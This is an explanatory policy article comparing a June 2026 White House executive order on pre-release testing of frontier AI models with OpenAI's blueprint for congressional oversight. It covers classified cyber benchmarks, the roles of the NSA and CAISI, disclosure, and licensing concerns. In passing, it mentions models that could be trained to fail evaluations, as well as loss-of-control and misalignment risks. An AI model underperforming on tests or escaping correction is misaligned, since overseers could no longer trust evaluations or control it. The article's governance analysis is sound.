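# OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI oversight and where it differs from the White House

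## What OpenAI and the White House published in June 2026

In the first week of June 2026, the White House and OpenAI each published a plan for how the US government should test the most capable AI models before release. The White House plan is an executive order, and OpenAI's is a nine-page policy paper written mainly for Congress. Under the order, participation is voluntary and agencies test only a model's hacking ability. OpenAI wants Congress to require testing for the most capable models, assign it to a civilian office, and extend it to other dangers, including biological weapons and models that escape human control.

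President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ("the June order") on June 2. The Federal Register published the official text on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also has June 2 on its cover.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies one year may be ordinary the next, so any law on frontier models has to set a cutoff. The June order uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities (its ability to find weaknesses in software and break in through them) pass a threshold that the government sets.

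Trump's June order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as covered, while OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the centre of federal oversight. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks. It is part of the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War. CAISI is a civilian office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It already tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with leading labs, which the Commerce Department announced earlier in 2026 (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

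Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. If Congress passed a frontier safety law with a preemption clause, California could no longer enforce its own rules on the matters the clause covered. The White House had been asking for something similar for months. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) dates an executive order against conflicting state laws to December 11, 2025, and legislative recommendations to March 20, 2026. The June order does nothing about state AI laws.

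### From Mythos to a cancelled ceremony

The administration was late to support examining AI models before release. Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI policies when he returned to office, and the White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists this as an achievement. The administration's attitude changed because of a single model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

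Anthropic disclosed in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human steering. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

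Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems first. It also said it was still discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury that same Tuesday to warn them about Mythos and whatever might follow it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in capability, so the problem was no longer limited to one cautious company. This was awkward for the government because only two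 months earlier the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and in effect blacklisted it.

It was unclear, apparently even within the White House, how far the administration meant to go. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require new models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). That would have been an approval requirement, meaning that developers could not release a model without the government's permission. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that the White House suggested the idea and backed away from it within 48 hours.

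The scheme that survived was voluntary, and the White House invited the heads of the big AI companies to watch Trump sign it on May 21. It called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar, all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters, citing America's lead over China. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a de facto licence.

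Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the whole draft, noted that some reports gave another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Both explanations may be true, but the later changes to the text fit the first better, since the main change addressed something the industry had complained about.

### What changed between May and June

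Trump signed the order privately on June 2. The lobbying and advisory firm BGR identifies two notable differences between the order and the May draft, both in the section on frontier models.

The first difference is how early a developer could give the government access to a covered frontier model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and the signed June order cuts this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The second difference is that the drafting agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. Under the May draft they would have consulted the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, directly. Under the June order they do so through the Secretary, a cabinet member whose role here is only consultative.

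Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The similarity is hard to dispute, since both versions contain the same disclaimer of any licensing power, the same classified benchmark and the same role for the NSA's director.

Under the Federal Register text, the 30-day access period runs until the developer releases the model to trusted partners, the organisations that get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. Quartz (2026), like many news accounts, instead described the period as access before public release. The public may have to wait longer than the partners, and the order sets no date for public release. The order also doesn't specify how the period would run for a developer that skipped the partner stage and released directly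 to the public. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a week of access would still be within the terms.

### The four parts of the order

Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 gave the committee responsible for national security systems, and the Secretary of War for military systems, until July 2 (30 days) to prioritise cyber defence. The Department of Homeland Security had the same deadline to act for civilian agencies through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue directives that those agencies must obey. CISA also had to get security tools, and where appropriate covered frontier models, to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Two smaller provisions called for a search for existing grant funds that could go to AI tools for detecting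 vulnerabilities and, within 60 days, wider hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

The second part, also in Section 2, is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The reasoning goes back to Mythos. If AI can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks, someone has to prevent duplicate scanning, check which findings are real, decide which to fix first and get the patches out. The order gives this job to the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and industry participation is voluntary. The Treasury is an odd choice. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes it to concern about the financial sector and to Bessent's own activity on the subject, and notes that the agencies with most of the technical expertise only advise. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) also describes a turf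 clash behind the choice, in which Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

Section 3 overlaps with OpenAI's proposal. It gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. Anthropic was already running something similar on its own. On the day Trump signed, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Mythos for about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. The last sentence of Section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

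Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crimes and relies on existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

The order therefore directs only federal agencies, and a developer that ignores Section 3 breaks no rule. The White House wanted it read that way. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models.

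### The three parts of the blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint builds on frontier safety legislation from California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI argues that the three measures are similar enough for Congress to adopt their shared provisions nationally, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Federal law would then preempt state rules on the same risks.

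The second part would make CAISI a permanent institution. Congress would write it into law and fund it, its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official, and it would get faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the staff and skill, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release, though CAISI could not block their release. OpenAI's most urgent concern in this part is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development accelerated by AI. It reports "early signs" of this in present systems and wants outside assessors to track progress between releases as well.

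The third part, the resilience plan, starts from the admission that no testing regime catches everything. Among its measures are:

- legal certainty for developers who share threat intelligence and safety findings with one another
- compatible safety rules and shared measurements among democratic countries
- tighter export controls on advanced chips, with more investment in computing and energy at home
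- a ban on frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation on federal agencies' own systems and devices
- public money for AI-enabled biodefence, cybersecurity and rapid response

The fourth item is the strongest, because a developer that wanted federal customers would need an evaluation even if Congress never required one before release.

OpenAI presents its proposals as building on the June order, which it calls "an important step forward", as well as on the state laws and CAISI's existing agreements. But it also writes that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Agencies could start carrying out the order immediately, while the blueprint has no effect until Congress passes a law.

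### The week in Washington

Trump's executive order and OpenAI's blueprint are both dated Tuesday, June 2, 2026, but accounts disagree about when the blueprint came out. The order was public by 12:48 p.m. that day, when Pompilio (2026) posted it in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The blueprint mentions the order by its full title, so OpenAI finished the text knowing what Trump was about to sign or had just signed. The company's web post, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), followed on Wednesday, June 3. That explains why SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) dates the blueprint's release to Tuesday, while a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), dates it to Wednesday.

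OpenAI staff had talked with officials for several weeks while the executive order was being drafted, and the company had arranged chief executive Sam Altman's trip to Washington before its release, according to Quartz. Altman welcomed the order on Tuesday with a post that ended "The new EO gets the balance right."

On Wednesday Altman went to the White House and then to Congress. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that the officials he met included Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* lists House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Senator Bernie Sanders and House Democrats who work on AI. Semafor's reporters also encountered Altman on his way into the office of House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. He told them that policymakers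 could reconcile the order with OpenAI's call for mandatory review.

Altman requested the talk with Sanders, which lasted nearly an hour and was mostly about the senator's plan for the public to own half of the big AI companies. Altman supported public ownership in principle but not the 50% figure. The next day, June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI bill.

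Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was less enthusiastic than Altman about the order. He warned at a briefing for reporters on Wednesday that many details were still unclear, Claims Journal reported. The 60-day period for designing the voluntary framework had just begun, so OpenAI had reason to press for a larger role for CAISI while the agencies were still deciding.

The company also had investors to consider, because it was preparing to list its shares later in 2026 at a valuation that could approach $1 trillion. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its own listing that week. OpenAI has since postponed its listing. In November its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and on December 1 EconoTimes narrowed that to the first half of the year (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027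 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

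## Which models would be tested, and by which agency

The June order selects models by one ability, hacking, which is measured with a classified test. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government examine "the most capable" models for many more dangers, but it doesn't define "most capable". A developer may therefore not be able to tell from either document whether its next model would qualify.

### The order's secret threshold

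Section 3(a) of the order requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a "classified benchmarking process", which would compare models' performance on a fixed set of tasks. The process covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the order's 30-day access arrangement applies only to models that meet it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn its own model's results.

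The NSA's director makes the final decision on where the threshold lies, after consulting others in the Department of War, the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. The Treasury helps build the benchmark but has no named part in that decision. Neither does the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, although the agencies consult it through NIST while they design the process.

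Exactly what the NSA's director decides is less clear than most summaries suggest. The Federal Register text gives the director "such a determination", and the determination mentioned just before is where to set the threshold, not whether a particular model meets it. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the text more broadly in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), which says the NSA has the final say over which models meet the threshold. Mingyan Liu takes the same view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and objects that one official would both set the standard and apply it, with nobody outside equipped to catch errors. The broad reading is probably right in practice, since the NSA will hold the test results.

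The agencies' August deadline passed without the public learning where the threshold is. A White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", and The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials went over the finished version with invited companies on August 4 and did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns.

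The White House told major developers in August that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on their own servers. The exclusion doesn't depend on how well a model can hack. Developers can't recall weights once other people have copied them, so testing before release would seem more useful for these models than for models kept on a developer's servers.

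### The blueprint's longer list

OpenAI wants developers to evaluate their models for five kinds of severe risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
- loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system
- misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend
- progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI)

This list is part of the companies' duties. The passage on CAISI's own pre-release evaluation is less specific, covering "frontier capabilities", the effectiveness of the safeguards and the resulting risk of the system as deployed. A bill based on the blueprint would have to settle whether CAISI must test for all five. Because the passage refers to risk "as deployed", CAISI could rate the same model as less dangerous behind strong safeguards than without them, while Section 3(a) covers only what a model can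 do.

OpenAI says even less about the cutoff. Pre-release evaluation would apply to "the most capable frontier models", but OpenAI gives no qualifying test score or amount of computing power and doesn't say who would choose one. The blueprint leaves three other cutoffs undefined. Annual audits would apply to "large" frontier developers, periodic outside assessments to developers above "specified capability thresholds", and repeat evaluations to new versions of a model that cross "clear thresholds". Congress would have to define all four cutoffs or leave them to CAISI.

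The June order and the blueprint could treat the same model very differently. Suppose a developer has a general-purpose model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen but is mediocre at finding software flaws. Under the order, the developer may ask the government whether the model is covered. It wouldn't be, because the benchmark measures hacking, so the early-access arrangement wouldn't apply. Under the blueprint, the model could need a CAISI evaluation before release if it ranked among the most capable overall. The evaluators could then examine what information about pathogens it can provide and whether the developer's safeguards keep that information from users.

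The blueprint covers more risks than the order, but its testing requirement could miss some models that the order covers. For example, a developer might train a smaller model mainly to break into software. That model could easily exceed the NSA's threshold without being among "the most capable" by any general measure.

The order's narrow scope also has a practical justification: some of the broader tests don't exist yet. In a provision-by-provision analysis of OpenAI's paper published on June 18, 2026, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that loss of control and RSI have no accepted measurement. OpenAI admits as much for RSI, since it wants CAISI to develop the methods. A law requiring those tests now would require something nobody yet knows how to do. Testing for hacking is further along but still not easy. The Frontier Model Forum, the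 labs' own industry body, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging".

Khan also notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out harms such as privacy violations, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She considers the narrow focus on catastrophe defensible but convenient for OpenAI, because the omitted harms drive most AI regulation and its continuing costs for companies.

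### Where to put the line

The usual alternative to testing a model's capabilities is to measure the computing power used to train it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the two methods. California's SB 1047, the House draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, and an earlier federal rule all set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

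A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, which is its great advantage, but it is a poor guide to danger. A company can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, and better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute. Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can also make a model much more capable at little extra cost. A benchmark avoids these problems because it measures abilities directly. But testers can't run it until the model exists, and by then the developer has spent most of the money and may have promised customers a release date.

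OpenAI's Chris Lehane raised the secrecy of the threshold on June 3, asking "When do you hit the capability threshold?" in remarks to Politico that SiliconANGLE quoted. He added that much of the conversation would be about whether the government could "establish some criteria". The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the blueprint, which has no criteria. Under the blueprint, however, Congress would normally write the cutoff into a public statute or have CAISI set it by a public rule.

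There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, or train it to fail them, and foreign hackers would be interested in what the NSA considers dangerous. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but thinks the government can still publish the threshold. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures at which controls began, so companies could determine their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified testing. That would answer Lehane's question without revealing the test, but neither the order nor the blueprint includes this approach.

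OpenAI writes that a safety framework shouldn't create unnecessary barriers for startups, and it says that focusing on the most capable systems would avoid them. Khan replies that the paper claims this protection but doesn't provide it. The audits and the pre-release evaluation would still act as a "tollbooth" when a startup tries to enter the top tier, because a new entrant, unlike an established lab, can't spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue. In her view, whether the rule protects newcomers or incumbents depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who bears the cost.

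### What CAISI is

CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present role and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. MeriTalk quoted him complaining about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that the center would still check that commercial systems were secure. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The blueprint predates this change and uses CAISI.

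CAISI's main asset is its access to the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). These cover evaluations of models for national security risks before public release. Lehane's main argument for CAISI at the June 3 briefing was that it could already do "sophisticated testing" and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had already shared information with it.

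The agreements are voluntary, but they narrow the gap in the June order. NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside cybersecurity as risks the office concentrates on. The developer of the biology model described above could still submit it to CAISI under an existing agreement, even though the NSA's process would not cover it. The page doesn't mention loss of control or RSI.

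CAISI is very small for the job OpenAI has in mind. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it also counts part of a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Both figures are well below the $26 million a year that IFP thinks even a limited version of the center would need to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards.

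CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since then, and ABC News reports that other staff have left too.

The center has also become less open since the June order. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on June 26 about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, according to the letter his office released (2026). In November, ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The stop may not have been total. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so either the instruction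 took effect after that assessment or it didn't cover Chinese models.

This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring CAISI. A civilian office is easier to hold to account than an intelligence agency mainly because it can publish its findings. If the White House can order it not to publish, its civilian status does much less to make it accountable.

### What OpenAI wants for CAISI

OpenAI knows that the office isn't ready, and it makes five requests for the period before evaluations become mandatory:

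- **A statute and money.** OpenAI names no sum. The House Science Committee took a step towards the statute on June 25, when it advanced a bill by Obernolte to put the office into law, as described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte offered an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million and then withdrew it, FedScoop reported.
- **A senior boss.** A direct line to a Cabinet member would move the office up a level, since it now sits inside NIST.
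- **Fast hiring.** CAISI would get powers like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department's semiconductor subsidy program, so that it could recruit quickly and pay competitively. Specialists from outside could also serve temporary tours of duty.
- **People and data from the security agencies.** National security and scientific departments would support evaluations in their own fields and immediately make staff and information available.
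- **Classified computing.** CAISI could have its own secure machines or use those of another agency or a commercial provider.

Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to recruit people who have worked at frontier labs, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. She thinks it is close to unavoidable that some would later go back, and that CAISI would need rules to manage this revolving door, including recusal, firewalls against conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The blueprint sets out a hiring plan but none of these rules, so an engineer on a two-year tour from OpenAI could, in principle, help evaluate OpenAI's next model or a competitor's. Khan also doubts that the CHIPS model would close the pay gap with industry, though it would speed up recruitment.

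Since OpenAI asked for CAISI to have a direct line to the Cabinet, the White House has asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the center could soften its findings to please the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. OpenAI proposed a formal reporting line set by statute, which would at least make clear who was responsible for an order to alter or withhold a result.

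### The case for the NSA

If the tests only measure whether a model can hack, the NSA is the stronger candidate to run them. It knows which weaknesses foreign governments exploit, employs specialists in attack and defence, and has secure facilities for running dangerous tests. It can also test models on military and foreign networks, and a civilian standards office has nothing comparable. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA is experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos, using them to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well they find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

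OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, cybersecurity expertise and secure computing among the federal resources that no private company can replicate. Most of the cyber resources it lists are at the NSA or other security agencies, not at CAISI.

The argument is weaker for the other risks, because expertise in breaking into networks doesn't help much in judging whether a model could assist with a pathogen or escape its developers' control. The NSA also has its own interest in the models. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, told an industry event in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it, Defense One reported. He didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system. Because the NSA will also decide which models the government sees early, its interest in using them gives it a reason to set the threshold low.

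Liu proposes keeping the NSA's strengths while adding an outside check. Research centers that the Defense Department already sponsors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could assess the evaluation standards, and the agencies would still make the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. It would not make the process more open to the public, since the same classification would apply.

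### A dispute about who leads

OpenAI's blueprint and the June order would both use civilian and national security agencies, but they differ over which kind is in charge. The blueprint would have national security agencies support CAISI with people and data, while the June order has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI's current job description also includes working with the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's wish to avoid concentrating power in the NSA as a common theme of the blueprint (*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). That may well be OpenAI's motive, but the blueprint never mentions the NSA.

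Which agency leads still matters a good deal, because the lead agency chooses what to test and what to publish, and the others can only advise. Cooperation would also be harder to arrange under OpenAI's plan than the blueprint suggests. Khan points out that CAISI's staff would need clearances to receive secret material, and that other agencies don't yet have channels for feeding it into an evaluation run by the Commerce Department. She thinks sharing the intelligence may be harder than gathering it. The NSA's process avoids most of this problem because the NSA already has the secret material.

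### Whether secret testing becomes licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, prefers CAISI for a different reason. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball argues that having a civilian agency test in "primarily non-classified ways" would keep testing from becoming a licensing regime. He says classification, as in the June order, raises the risk of a "de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system". Sacks reportedly gave a similar warning in May, and Ball adds secrecy as a cause of the risk.

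A developer that doesn't know the threshold has to ask the government whether its model is covered. If officials then express a concern, the developer can't check the finding against a published standard, and, as De Mooy writes, nobody can meaningfully challenge a determination they don't understand. The safest course is to wait until the officials are satisfied. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that the order doesn't specify any consequences for staying out, which could leave agencies room to create incentives for taking part. The developer would then need permission in practice, although Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority to require it.

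Events since June support Ball's fear about the outcome more than his explanation of it. Semafor reported that the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit its next model to government-approved users. The request came weeks before the August deadline for the classified benchmark, so the government didn't need a finished secret test to influence a release.

Moving the work to CAISI would not entirely remove classification. OpenAI wants CAISI to have classified computers, and the May agreements provide for testing in classified environments, even though NIST's page lists CAISI's role as leading "unclassified evaluations". An open process would make it easier for a developer to see and dispute the grounds for an objection, but the White House could still object. Mowshowitz, who also prefers CAISI, expects that if a test result were alarming enough, the executive branch would act with or without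 authorisation from Congress, and the major labs would cooperate.

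## Required testing without a power to block release

Under both OpenAI's blueprint and the June order, a developer can release a model even if it does badly in testing. The blueprint would require the developer to submit the model for testing before release and then publish the evaluators' findings, while the order requires neither.

### The blueprint's evaluation, step by step

OpenAI wants Congress to require evaluations only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". It doesn't explain who would decide when CAISI is ready, and if nobody did, the requirement would never begin. Congress could set a date, have the Commerce Secretary certify that the office is ready, or tie the start to a level of funding. The wait could be long, since IFP says the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI and estimates that the office would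 need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan already expects of it.

Once required testing began, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for CAISI evaluation before public release. Labs already submit models voluntarily. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see the models' underlying abilities.

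Small updates wouldn't restart the process, because OpenAI wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model, watches how people use it and keeps revising it.

CAISI would then report its findings and recommend mitigations, such as a stricter filter on questions about pathogens. It could only recommend them, because OpenAI defines CAISI's role as "not to approve or block deployments".

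The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose publicly what CAISI found and how the developer responded. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the disclosure has to come before the release. A bill should require it to, so that customers and officials can read the findings in time to object.

If developers have the duty to publish, that duty would still stand if the White House told CAISI to withhold its findings, as Senator Budd feared in June. But the developer would be summarising criticism of its own product. OpenAI allows companies to redact their transparency reports to protect security and trade secrets, and Khan objects that these categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposes that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator. The same check would suit CAISI's findings, some of which will rest on classified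 material.

Congress would also set CAISI a deadline. If the office missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI doesn't say how many days CAISI should get or when the count would start. "Other constraints" could also cover a delay that the developer caused, perhaps by giving the evaluators patchy access, so a bill would need to pause the countdown in that case.

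A developer that released a system after a missed deadline could still lose the federal government as a customer, because OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated frontier systems in federal agencies would still apply. This gives the developer some incentive to see the evaluation finished. The strength of that incentive depends on what "recognized" means, since an assessment by a private firm might be enough.

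### What Sections 3(b) and 3(c) of the order provide

Section 3(b) of the June order lists what developers "would be able to" do but requires none of it. Mainly, they could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and choose those partners with officials. The Federal Register text attaches conditions to that access on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which mostly protect the developer.

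Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and software companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15. The government's access could begin on September 1, 30 days before the banks and companies get the model and 75 days before the public release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) instead describes 30 days of testing before general release. On that reading, the government would first see the model on October 16, 15 days after the banks.

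Once the government has the model, Section 3(b) doesn't require agencies to test it within the 30 days, write up what they find, recommend changes or publish anything. It also sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. This could give officials some leverage over developers, who will want their own customers on the list.

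Analysts disagree about how much this adds. CSIS considers it largely an extension of existing practice to more agencies, since most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. But Khan writes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* that early access gives national security agencies "visibility they have long lacked". They can both be right, because the NSA had no relationship with the top labs comparable to CAISI's, according to a June 3 Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel.

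Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing power, but Congress could still pass an approval requirement. Section 5 also expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws.

Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials turned the voluntary process into a licence in practice, a developer couldn't sue them for breaching Section 3(c), though it might have a claim under another law.

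| | June order | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to take part? | No | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity |
| When does the government get the model? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Before public release, for a period Congress would set |
| What does the developer get back? | An assessment, if officials think it appropriate | Findings and recommended mitigations |
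| What must the public learn? | Nothing | The findings and the developer's response |
| What if the government runs late? | No rule, and the developer may release at any time | The developer may release without penalty |
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer |

The largest labs already submit their models, so the duty to publish would probably change more for them than the duty to take part. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model. He noted that the process was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it." The public learned that the review had taken place but had no right under the order to see the result. A compulsory process would matter more for a lab that refused to cooperate, or for a newcomer that had no agreement with the government.

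### What Altman asked Congress for

OpenAI announced on June 3 that Altman would argue against making developers obtain government approval before they release new models. According to Rozen's Reuters report, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, he also wanted Congress to increase funding for AI testing at the Commerce Department, and OpenAI wanted the department to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Rozen also points out that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, and that federal requirements could hurt its profits if they slowed releases or forced changes to products.

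OpenAI opposed compulsory approval but supported compulsory testing. The company's *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026), also dated June 3, calls for a federal framework that would "require CAISI to conduct evaluations of the most capable frontier models". That phrase alone puts the duty on CAISI and leaves open whether a developer could refuse, but the blueprint would require the models to undergo evaluation before release. Some coverage mistook OpenAI's position for a defence of voluntary testing. The executive order's process is voluntary, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* called the trip "in effect, an argument to keep it that way".

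The confusion is understandable, because The Next Web presents a choice between a voluntary review and a mandatory licence, and OpenAI's proposal is neither. Altman had also just praised a voluntary order for getting the balance right.

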